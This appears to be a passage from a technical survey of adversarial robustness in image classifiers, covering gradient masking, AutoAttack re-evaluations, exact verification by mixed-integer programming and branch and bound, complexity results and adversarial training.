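A defence can also add noise to the image or resize it at random. Each run of the network then gives a different gradient, and a single one may be a poor estimate of the average. Attackers can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they ran Auto-PGD on three randomised classifiers as part of AutoAttack. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 5.9, 22.6 and 26.5 percentage points lower than the developers had reported. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that the apparent robustness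 of newer defences that clean images with a diffusion model also collapsed when attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws.

Very deep computations can also make gradients useless. Some defences run an optimisation loop on the image before classifying it, and the gradient through the loop is a product with one factor for each pass. If each factor is 0.5, a hundred passes shrink the gradient to about $10^{-30}$ of its size, and if each is 2, they enlarge it by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged.

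Very large scores can cause masking without any special component, because they can make the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero. In all these cases, an attacker who knows the cause of the masking can usually work around it.

### Masking that training produces

Training can also curve the loss surface itself, which leaves no component to switch off. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that the loss of networks trained against one-step attacks curved sharply close to the images. In one such network the gradient's average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinarily trained version, so the gradient had not vanished.

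In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) measured how the loss changes along the gradient direction in many CIFAR-10 networks. In an undefended network the loss rises quickly and stays high, and in a robust one it rises only a little. In a masked network it rises sharply very near the image and then drops, so a full-length step lands far beyond the peak.

Masking can appear even when training uses a multi-step attack. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that minimises

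$$\text{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x' \in B} \text{KL}\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much the network's probabilities for a changed image $x'$ differ from those for the original. A larger β puts more weight on keeping the two sets of probabilities the same.

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave very different results.

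| Run | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network did better against PGD, but AutoAttack broke it far more often. Researchers who use PGD to choose among training runs, or among saved versions of one run, could therefore pick the masked network because masking makes PGD less likely to find adversarial examples.

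Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. At β = 1, all 10 runs were unstable at every batch size and learning rate they tried. At β = 3, 7 of 10 runs were unstable with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, and larger batches and lower learning rates reduced that number. At β = 6, no more than 1 run in 10 was unstable at any setting.

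To follow the masking during training, they used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For a point $x_k$ that PGD has reached, it is

$$\text{FOSC}(x_k) = \max_{x' \in B} \, \langle x' - x_k, \nabla_x L(x_k) \rangle,$$

which is how much further the loss could rise inside the ball if the current slopes held everywhere. In the earlier one-pixel example, $L(a) = 1 + 4a - 20a^2$ with a limit of 0.3, FOSC is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 at the start and zero at the peak. A high value after many steps means that PGD has not settled at a maximum. In the unstable run FOSC rose sharply within a single epoch (one pass through the training data), while accuracy under PGD changed only slightly.

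Li and colleagues blame the KL term. The search during training looks for changes in the network's own probabilities rather than errors against the true label, and they suggest that the network overfits to this search. In the epoch when FOSC first rose, the weight gradient of the KL term spiked while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. At times the network even classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. This evidence is suggestive but comes mainly from one unstable run. Some runs recovered without intervention. They propose adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC passes a threshold.

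### What the 2020 re-test found

Published robustness figures can be too high, as Croce and Hein found in 2020 when they used AutoAttack to re-test 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure for 13 of the networks, and more than 30 points below for 8 of those. The largest drop was for an MNIST network, from a reported 64.25% to zero. By contrast, two networks trained with CURE each lost less than three points.

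Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 93.52% on clean images to 89.48%. The same search with the targeted DLR loss found an adversarial example for every image, so the true robust accuracy was zero. The developers had reported 31.4%, so their attack was better than cross-entropy PGD but still missed adversarial examples for nearly a third of the images.

Croce and Hein compared each of the four attacks in AutoAttack with the best attack on the same network, and each fell short on some networks. The largest shortfall was 89 points for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss. On one CIFAR-10 network, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28%. Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

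Square Attack, which uses random search, was the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. On one of them, the network of Mądry and colleagues, it reduced accuracy on 10,000 test images to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for Auto-PGD, so it broke at least 201 images that Auto-PGD did not. Part of this gap comes from the choice of gradient attack, because one using the untargeted DLR loss with five restarts reduced accuracy to 89.75%. That attack still missed at least 119 images that Square Attack broke.

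### Sampling gradients instead of following them

Weng and colleagues proposed the CLEVER score in 2018 to estimate a lower bound on robustness without running an attack. If the margin at an image is $m$ and cannot fall by more than $L$ per unit of distance anywhere nearby, then no adversarial example lies closer than $m/L$. The smallest such $L$ is the local Lipschitz constant. To estimate this constant, CLEVER measures the length of the gradient at randomly sampled points and uses statistics to estimate the largest value nearby.

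This method fails on the bump, just as PGD does. The gradient is zero at every random sample, so the estimated $L$ is zero and the network appears robust at any distance. The true $L$ is 255 and the margin at $x_0$ is 1, so the correct bound is 1/255.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) makes the same objection using a staircase function, which rounds every pixel value up to the next of 255 levels before an ordinary, fragile network classifies the image. The rounding hardly changes how the network works, but it makes the gradient zero at almost every point.

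CLEVER's theory does not cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, as the theory requires, but random samples almost never land on a ramp. If ramps take up a billionth of each step, the chance that any of the 3,072 values in a random CIFAR-10 image lies on a ramp is about 3 in a million.

Goodfellow added that this can happen by accident when a gradient rounds to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. The staircase example shows that a high CLEVER score doesn't guarantee robustness, because the score is an estimate of a lower bound and the estimate can be too high. The example was constructed, so it doesn't show how often CLEVER goes wrong on ordinary networks.

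### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

AutoAttack has reduced this problem but not ended it. In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan published a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", which appeared highly robust without adversarial training. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to them, and feeds them to one network. Classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a score for every class. A rule called CrossMax then rescales the scores and, for each class, takes the third-highest across the layers.

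The defence seemed trustworthy because it did well under AutoAttack and its gradients looked meaningful. An attack with no distance limit, starting from a blank image and aiming for "cat", produced cat-like features. Earlier robust networks had shown the same property, which suggested that gradient search was working.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the published code and attacked it at ε = 8/255. When they plotted the loss around an image, it was full of spikes. Most came from the defence's randomness, and the loss became much smoother when they used the same random draw each time. CrossMax, which combines the layers' scores, also masked gradients, so they attacked a version that averages the scores instead and then tested the resulting images on the real defence.

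| Attack (each row from the fourth adds to the one above) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack the averaging version, test on the real one | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Tuned steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from 100 test images and vary by about two points between runs, which is far too little to explain the fall. None of the techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a standard set of attacks is not enough and that evaluators need adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. They also point out that interpretable gradients, which robust networks often have, do not make a network robust.

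Their first version contained an error, which Fort found. It ran several attack stages in a row and measured the distance limit in each stage from the output of the previous one, so the changes could grow to ten times the permitted size. For the corrected version, they saved the final images to disk and used a separate program to check the distances and the network's predictions.

### Tests for masking and what they miss

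Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. With more steps an attack should do at least as well, so the iterative search is probably stuck.
- An attack without access to gradients beats one with full access to the network.
- An attack with no distance limit fails on some images. Such an attack can turn any image into any other, so it should always succeed.
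- Random sampling finds adversarial examples in a ball where gradient search finds none.
- A larger distance limit does not make the attack more successful.

Some of these signs are visible in published results before anyone runs an attack. The Sabre paper reported about 92.66% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5. Carlini points out that this is impossible, because a change of 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey. On a speech dataset, the paper reported accuracy rising from 83.57% with no attack to 95.68% under twenty steps of PGD.

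Another test, from Zimmermann and colleagues, checks the attack instead of the network. It retrains the last layer so that every input has a nearby adversarial example, then runs the attack on the modified network. A sound attack should succeed on every input. The attack used in the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere succeeded on only 60%, so this test would have shown before publication that the attack was too weak.

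Passing the tests is weaker evidence than failing them. One network in Gomes's experiments, trained with a limit on the size of its weight updates, had 54% accuracy under FGSM and 11.5% under PGD at a distance limit of 8/255. Its accuracy was 41% under an attack that doesn't use gradients. PGD reduced accuracy to 4% at twice the distance limit and to zero with no limit. The network therefore showed none of the four warning signs that can be checked with these figures. But AutoAttack reduced its accuracy at 8/255 to zero, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for 11.5% of the images. Gomes still classed the network as masked because its accuracy was much higher under FGSM than under AutoAttack.

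A modified bump network can pass all five tests and still have an adversarial example within 8/255. Its surface slopes gently instead of being flat, so without the bump it would be a linear classifier whose answer flips at a distance of 20/255. The bump is high enough to flip the answer at $c$ and lies away from the path that PGD follows. At 8/255, one-step attacks, iterative attacks, gradient-free attacks and random sampling all fail. At 20/255 and beyond, gradient attacks succeed, as they should. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of tests might not cover every case.

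A network that fails a test for gradient masking may still have some robustness. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, a gradient-free attack beat Auto-PGD by two points, which is a warning sign of masking, but the network still withstood AutoAttack on 88.50% of images. Gomes therefore argues that researchers should measure the degree of masking instead of treating it as present or absent.

### Automating the re-evaluations

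Breaking a defence by hand takes an expert's time, so researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do it. In the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an agent receives a defence's paper and code and must produce images that fool the defence. Success is easy to check by measuring the defence's accuracy on those images.

Assembling the benchmark was difficult. From more than 600,000 papers, the researchers selected 211 that described varied defences with public code, but they could get the code running for only 46. Those 46 papers gave 51 implementations. The researchers added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course, which cover similar ideas in much cleaner code.

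Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report in the conference version that their agents together broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4, a language model from Anthropic, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on research code. AI companies have released much stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

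Talluri's AUTO-ART screens networks for masking before running attacks that need a lot of compute. The screening combines FOSC with a measure of how well the network's internal features separate the classes. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masking. The other 8% were false alarms, but we can't tell from this how many masked networks the screening missed. FOSC would not flag the sloping network with the bump, for example, because PGD ends at the corner of the ball where the linear part of the loss is highest, and FOSC is zero there.

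## Exact search and its computational cost

Given enough time, an exact search can determine whether the ball contains an adversarial example, even one that gradient attacks miss, because it works from the network's equations rather than from its slope at a few points. In the worst case, the time required grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) formulates the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need rewriting.

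Suppose a ReLU takes the input $s$ and gives the output $h = \max(s, 0)$, and that $s$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. A switch $a$ records whether the ReLU is on (1) or off (0). The constraints are

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge s, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le s - l(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

If $a = 0$, the third constraint forces $h$ to be zero, and the second then requires $s \le 0$. If $a = 1$, the fourth constraint becomes $h \le s$, which together with the second gives $h = s$, and the first then requires $s \ge 0$. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs of $s$ and $h$ that the ReLU produces.

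Further constraints keep each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 1, and require some wrong class to score at least as high as the correct one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the pixel values among them are an adversarial example. If it proves that none exist, the proof is a certificate. To find the nearest adversarial example, the solver drops the fixed ε and minimises the distance from the original instead.

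### Branch and bound

Whole-number variables make the problem hard, so the solver starts by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program, which is quick to solve but allows a ReLU's output to exceed its true value. With input bounds $l = -2$ and $u = 3$ and an input of $s = 0$, setting the switch to $a = 0.4$ allows an output of up to 1.2, although the true output is 0.

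Take a network whose margin depends on the change $t$ to a single pixel value, where $t$ can be anything from −1 to 1:

$$m(t) = 0.6 - \operatorname{ReLU}(t) + 2\operatorname{ReLU}(t - 0.5).$$

The lowest margin is 0.1, at $t = 0.5$, so there is no adversarial example. The relaxed program gives −0.15 at the same point because it lets the first ReLU output 0.75 instead of 0.5. Running the network at $t = 0.5$ shows that this point is not an adversarial example, so the solver splits the problem into two cases. When the first ReLU is off, $t$ is at most 0 and the margin is always 0.6. When it is on, the lowest margin is 0.1. Both margins are positive, which completes the proof. If the constant were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the second case would give −0.1 at $t = 0.5$, which would be a real adversarial example.

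This method is called branch and bound. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes it as the state of the art, because it uses fast approximate bounds wherever they suffice and splits only where they produce a false alarm. Verifiers for image networks split on neurons, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains, because splitting the ranges of the pixel values would create too many pieces. Halving each range in a CIFAR-10 image just once gives $2^{3072}$ pieces.

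Each of $n$ ReLUs can be on or off, so the search may need up to $2^n$ cases, but many ReLUs never switch inside a small ball and need no splitting. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, at ε = 0.1. In the network trained to make proofs easier, an average of 121 ReLUs per image could switch. That allows about $10^{36}$ combinations, but the solver examined an average of only two cases per image and took 3.5 seconds. In the adversarially trained network, 546 ReLUs could switch, and the solver took 136 seconds.

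### Why no exact method is fast on every network

Computer scientists classify a problem by how the time to solve it grows with its size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP contains those whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

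Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed one by running the network. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced an early exact solver and proved that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that the special case of deciding whether an adversarial example exists is also NP-complete, under ℓ∞ and other norms.

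The proof rests on the fact that a ReLU network can compute a logical formula. In the problem 3SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". Let each variable be a pixel value, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The quantity

$$\operatorname{ReLU}\big(1 - p - (1 - q) - r\big)$$

is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. A second term for each variable, $p - \operatorname{ReLU}(2p - 1)$, is zero only when the pixel is fully black or fully white. Add up all these terms, and let the network give the wrong answer only when the total is below 0.1. Any image with so low a total turns into a solution of the formula when every pixel is rounded to 0 or 1.

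The network correctly classifies a plain grey image with every value at 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the ball around it contains every possible image, so it contains an adversarial example exactly when the formula has a solution. An exact attack that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such formula quickly.

Proving that no adversarial example exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. An adversarial image is a short proof that an adversarial example exists, but there is no known short proof of absence that works for every network. A branch-and-bound proof of absence may have to list exponentially many cases.

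Finding robust weights is harder still. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights gives every image in the ball the same answer, which puts a search over images inside a search over weights. Marro and Lombardi proved that this is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, even for a single image. This class contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could get the answer to any NP question in one step. In the theorem, the weights must also satisfy a given condition, which can be any that is quick to check. Without one, the problem would be trivial, because setting all the weights to zero gives every image the same answer.

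These completeness theorems don't depend on any unproved assumption, but the conclusion that the problems have no polynomial-time algorithm does depend on one. For the first two problems, the assumption is P ≠ NP. Finding robust weights is strictly harder than finding attacks only if the polynomial hierarchy, which includes NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ as levels, does not collapse. Marro and Lombardi treated both assumptions as conjectures in 2023. If P = NP, all three problems would have polynomial-time algorithms, though perhaps not practical ones.

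### From the worst case to trained networks

If P ≠ NP, no exact algorithm is fast on every network, but one may still be fast on a particular trained network. The networks in the proofs encode logical puzzles, which image classifiers are not trained to do. Marro and Lombardi say that they chose networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise, and that average-case results would need assumptions about the data and the training. The solver that examined about two cases per image shows that a real network can be far from the worst case.

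NP-completeness rules out a guarantee that gradient attacks succeed on every network, but they can still succeed on nearly all the networks that people use.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that attackers keep breaking published defences partly because training a robust network is computationally harder than attacking one. The theorem is consistent with this pattern but weak evidence for the explanation. Many of the broken defences had specific faults, such as rounding steps that hid the gradient, which have little to do with how hard it is to find robust weights.

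Defending can be easier than attacking when the defence runs at test time. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack scheme runs an exact attack on each incoming image and flags the image if the attack finds another within ε that the network classifies differently. It therefore flags any adversarial example within ε of a correctly classified original, since the original is such an image. Fooling the scheme from further away than ε is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which is harder than running it. But the scheme also flags every genuine image close to a decision boundary, so it is only useful if the network is already fairly robust, and each check takes as much computation as an exact attack.

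### How close heuristic attacks come to the optimum

Exact search can show how close ordinary attacks come to the smallest change that fools a network. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made this comparison using Reluplex on a very small MNIST network with three layers of 24 neurons each. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong digits, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for the nearest image that the network classifies as that digit. They then used Reluplex to narrow down the true smallest distance by repeatedly halving the interval that contained it.

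Under ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinarily trained network. In those 38, the attack's adversarial examples were at an average distance of 0.042 from the original image, and the nearest adversarial examples were at 0.038. Carlini and colleagues report an average improvement of about 12%, but in many cases the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's. In these cases, the gradient had first led the attack away from the nearest example, towards a worse local minimum. Taking a small step from the original image towards the nearest example made the attack converge there, while random steps did not help much.

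They also measured how adversarial training changed the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. In 35 cases, Reluplex finished the search on both the ordinary network and an adversarially trained copy. The average distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, so adversarial training had done more than defeat the attacks available at the time. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the nearest example moved closer, by an average of 12.8%.

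Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, published as the dataset UG100. They drew about 2,300 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained nine small networks per dataset, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. The networks combined three architectures with three kinds of training: ordinary, adversarial, and adversarial with changes that make exact search easier. They ran seven methods on each image, including PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and random noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example found. They then computed the true ℓ∞ distance to the nearest one with MIPVerify, the solver by Tjeng and colleagues.

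| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images left after removing solver crashes | 2,241 | 2,269 |
| Cases left out because the solver did not prove the optimum | 11.95% | 16.30% |
| Average overestimate, strong attack settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Average overestimate, faster attack settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Strong attacks within 1/255 of the true distance | 79.81% | 98.40% |

A straight line fitted to the two distances explained more than 99% of the variation on both datasets, so scaling the attack's result could correct most of the overestimate. The experiment with the strong settings, including the exact search, took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. The faster attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer.

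The missing cases weaken this result. The solver fails on the images where exact search is hardest. Attacks may also do worse on those images, but this can't be checked because nobody knows the true distances. The networks were also much less accurate than current ones. On CIFAR-10, the ordinarily trained networks classified 48% to 56% of clean images correctly, and the adversarially trained ones 45% to 51%. The result supports using a varied pool of attacks on small, conventional networks, but doesn't apply to a defence that masks its gradients.

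Even if an attack overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example only slightly on average, it can miss many adversarial examples within a fixed limit. If the nearest one is at distance 0.098 and the attack finds one only at 0.102, its estimate is 4% off, but it fails at a limit of 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues measured such failures on all 10,000 MNIST test images. For the five networks below, their solver determined whether each image had an adversarial example within the limit, so the robust accuracy is known exactly.

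| Network (MNIST) | ε | Wrong on clean images | Wrong under PGD | Exact figure | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 71 of 572 |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 27 of 249 |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 114 of 645 |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 309 of 1,439 |
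| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 976 of 2,285 |

The last column counts only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. Certified training, used in the last four rows, minimises an upper bound on the highest loss in the ball. PGD missed 11% of the vulnerable images at ε = 0.1 on the first of these networks and 43% at ε = 0.4 on the last. It was far more likely to miss an image whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the limit, as expected of an attack that slightly overestimates distances. The comparison predates AutoAttack, which would probably have found some of the examples that PGD missed.

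On CIFAR-10, the solver narrowed the adversarial error of a network with 107,496 ReLUs to between 77.29% and 77.60% at a perturbation size of 8/255. PGD gave an estimate of 76.52%. However, the network misclassified 72.93% of clean images, so exact search succeeded here on a classifier too inaccurate for practical use.

Newer exact formulations still find errors that PGD misses. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the on-off switches with a nonlinear condition that makes each ReLU's output equal either zero or its input. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this search found inputs with markedly lower margins than PGD did, over a wide range of distance limits.

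### Errors that exist but no feasible search can find

In the bump network, an attacker who reads the weights can find the adversarial example immediately. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that a classifier can also have errors that no feasible search will find, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier. Their construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce in a reasonable time but anyone with the matching public key can check.

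The construction starts with any classifier that has adversarial examples when an attacker may alter a limited number of input values (the ℓ0 norm). In the new task, every input consists of the old input, a short signature of it and the public key. The new classifier rejects the input if the signature is invalid and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer.

An attacker who alters the old input now needs a new signature for it. One exists and is short, so the complete adversarial example still lies close to the original. An attacker with unlimited time could find the signature by trying every possible one, but an attacker with realistic computing power could not find it. Attackers could avoid this search by replacing the public key with one whose secret key they know, so Garg and colleagues encode the public key with an error-correcting code. Changing the key then requires altering more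 values than the distance limit allows.

Garg and colleagues also constructed a two-class task in which the classifier must label every input, without being able to reject any. Attackers with limited computing power almost never succeed on this task, while those with unlimited computing power can make the classifier wrong about half the time.

They also proved a converse. If unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than limited ones on a task whose inputs are easy to generate, then there is an efficient way to generate logical formulas that almost always have solutions which no efficient algorithm can find. No such formulas exist if P = NP, so this kind of protection would not exist either.

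If every practical attack on these classifiers fails, that is good evidence that they are safe against practical attackers, even though their true robust accuracy is low and a certificate is impossible. Photographs lack the signatures these classifiers rely on, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for image classification. Improved attacks have repeatedly succeeded against image classifiers, which gives little reason to think their errors are computationally hard to find.

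### The reach of verifiers in 2025 and 2026

A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with bound propagation. Bound propagation carries linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer and runs fast on graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, in 2025 and 2026.

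Verifiers have improved greatly on small networks. The test networks in *Reluplex*, designed for avoiding aircraft collisions, each had 300 neurons and five inputs, and some of the original checks took days or never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three verifiers settled all 186 of these checks with a limit of about two minutes per check. Three verifiers also solved all 100 logical formulas, which had up to 100 variables, in a benchmark built much like the NP-completeness proof.

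Image networks remain harder. These are the 2025 results of α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Parameters | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| ResNet on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

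The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG16 network is by far the largest, but some of its 18 checks allowed changes to only a single pixel. The transformers are tiny, yet the verifier left 75 of 200 checks unsettled even at ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit. The first three benchmarks had a time limit of 100 seconds per image. Their designers had removed images that a simpler method could already prove robust, so the proportions are not certified accuracies. The 2026 competition again included all four benchmarks.

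Larger perturbation balls are harder to verify because more ReLUs can switch and the relaxed bounds become looser. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, point out that standard bound propagation also encloses the possible values at each layer in a box, which fits an ℓ2 ball loosely. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around the ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that factor is about 55. By tracking the shape more closely, Chiu and colleagues improved verified accuracy over earlier methods by between 17% and 57.5% on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and by between 27% and 63.5% when they added branch and bound.

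Mao and colleagues' benchmark showed that verified and attacked accuracy can be nearly equal for networks trained to be easy to verify, but that they differ widely for adversarially trained ones. The leading adversarially trained networks are much larger than those in the benchmark, so researchers can't yet use exact search to determine how many errors AutoAttack misses on them.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The 2025 competition included 50 checks from *SoundnessBench*, the benchmark with adversarial examples hidden from PGD. α,β-CROWN found an adversarial example in every case, which shows that exact search can find examples that gradient search tends to miss. Two other verifiers, CORA and NeuralSAT, reported proofs of robustness for 18 and 12 of these checks, all of which must be false because adversarial examples exist.

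Rounding makes even correct proofs less certain, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while a computer runs the network with limited precision. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same adversarial example could succeed on one machine and fail on another. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the verifier NNV came first with 190 proofs and no recorded errors. When the organisers accepted adversarial examples that missed by no more than a millionth, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV came last.

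For 2026, the organisers required every adversarial example to lie inside the ball exactly. If the network's output misses the condition for an error by at most 0.0001, the verifier that found the example still gets full points, but the example no longer counts against another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the verdict can still depend on the machine for inputs extremely close to the decision boundary.

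## What adversarial training optimises and what it guarantees

Adversarial training runs the attack while the network is still learning and fits the network to whatever the attack finds. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as finding the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the highest loss in the ball $B(x)$ around an image $x$ of class $y$. The expectation averages this over all images, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the average. With ε = 0, the ball contains only the image itself and the formula describes ordinary training.

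A low enough ρ would guarantee a minimum robust accuracy. If the cross-entropy loss stays below ln 2, about 0.69, throughout the ball around an image, the correct class has more than half of the probability everywhere in it, so the ball contains no adversarial example. Since ρ is the average over images of the highest loss in each ball, the highest loss can reach 0.69 for at most a fraction ρ/0.69 of the images. With ρ = 0.1, robust accuracy would be at least 85%.

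That argument holds only if training uses the true maximum loss in each ball, averaged over the images the network will receive in use. It also covers only changes inside the ball. Actual training falls short on all three points.

### One training step

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network by repeating these steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Keep the weights fixed, start from a random point in each image's ball, and take seven PGD steps.
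3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the points PGD reached, using the original labels.
4. Move the weights a little against the average gradient and discard those points.

Adversarial training takes eight forward and backward passes per image instead of one. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD within a batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used in training.

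A two-class linear classifier shows how adversarial training changes the weights. Its weights start at (1, 1), and an image of the first class has the values (0.9, 0.1) on a scale centred on zero. With ε = 0.2, the worst point in the ball is (0.7, −0.1), where the margin is 0.6 instead of 1.0. One gradient step of size 1 at that point changes the weights to about (1.25, 0.96), while the same step on the clean image gives about (1.24, 1.03). Adversarial training therefore lowers the second weight, which ordinary training raises, because an attacker can reverse the sign of any value smaller than ε.

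### Danskin's theorem and a mistaken corollary

When the weights change, the loss at the adversarial example changes, but the worst point in the ball may also move. Danskin's theorem says when training can ignore this movement. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the highest loss in the ball around one image. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights exists and varies continuously, then $\phi$ changes in a direction $h$ at the rate

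$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{x' \in X^*} \; h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x', y),$$

where $X^*$ is the set of all points in the ball with the highest loss. If there is only one such point, the gradient of $\phi$ is simply the gradient of the loss there. A small enough step against it lowers the highest loss, unless the gradient is zero.

Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that the gradient at any maximiser gives a descent direction, even when several points tie. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. The original proof shows that $\phi$ rises when the weights move along the gradient, but $\phi$ need not fall when they move the opposite way, because a maximum of several functions can have a kink from which it rises in both directions.

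Suppose two points tie for the highest loss, and their gradients with respect to two weights are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). Moving a small distance $t$ against the first gradient lowers the loss at the first point by $t$ but raises it at the second by $2t$, so the highest loss goes up however small the step. Moving in the direction (−1, −3) would lower both losses at the same rate.

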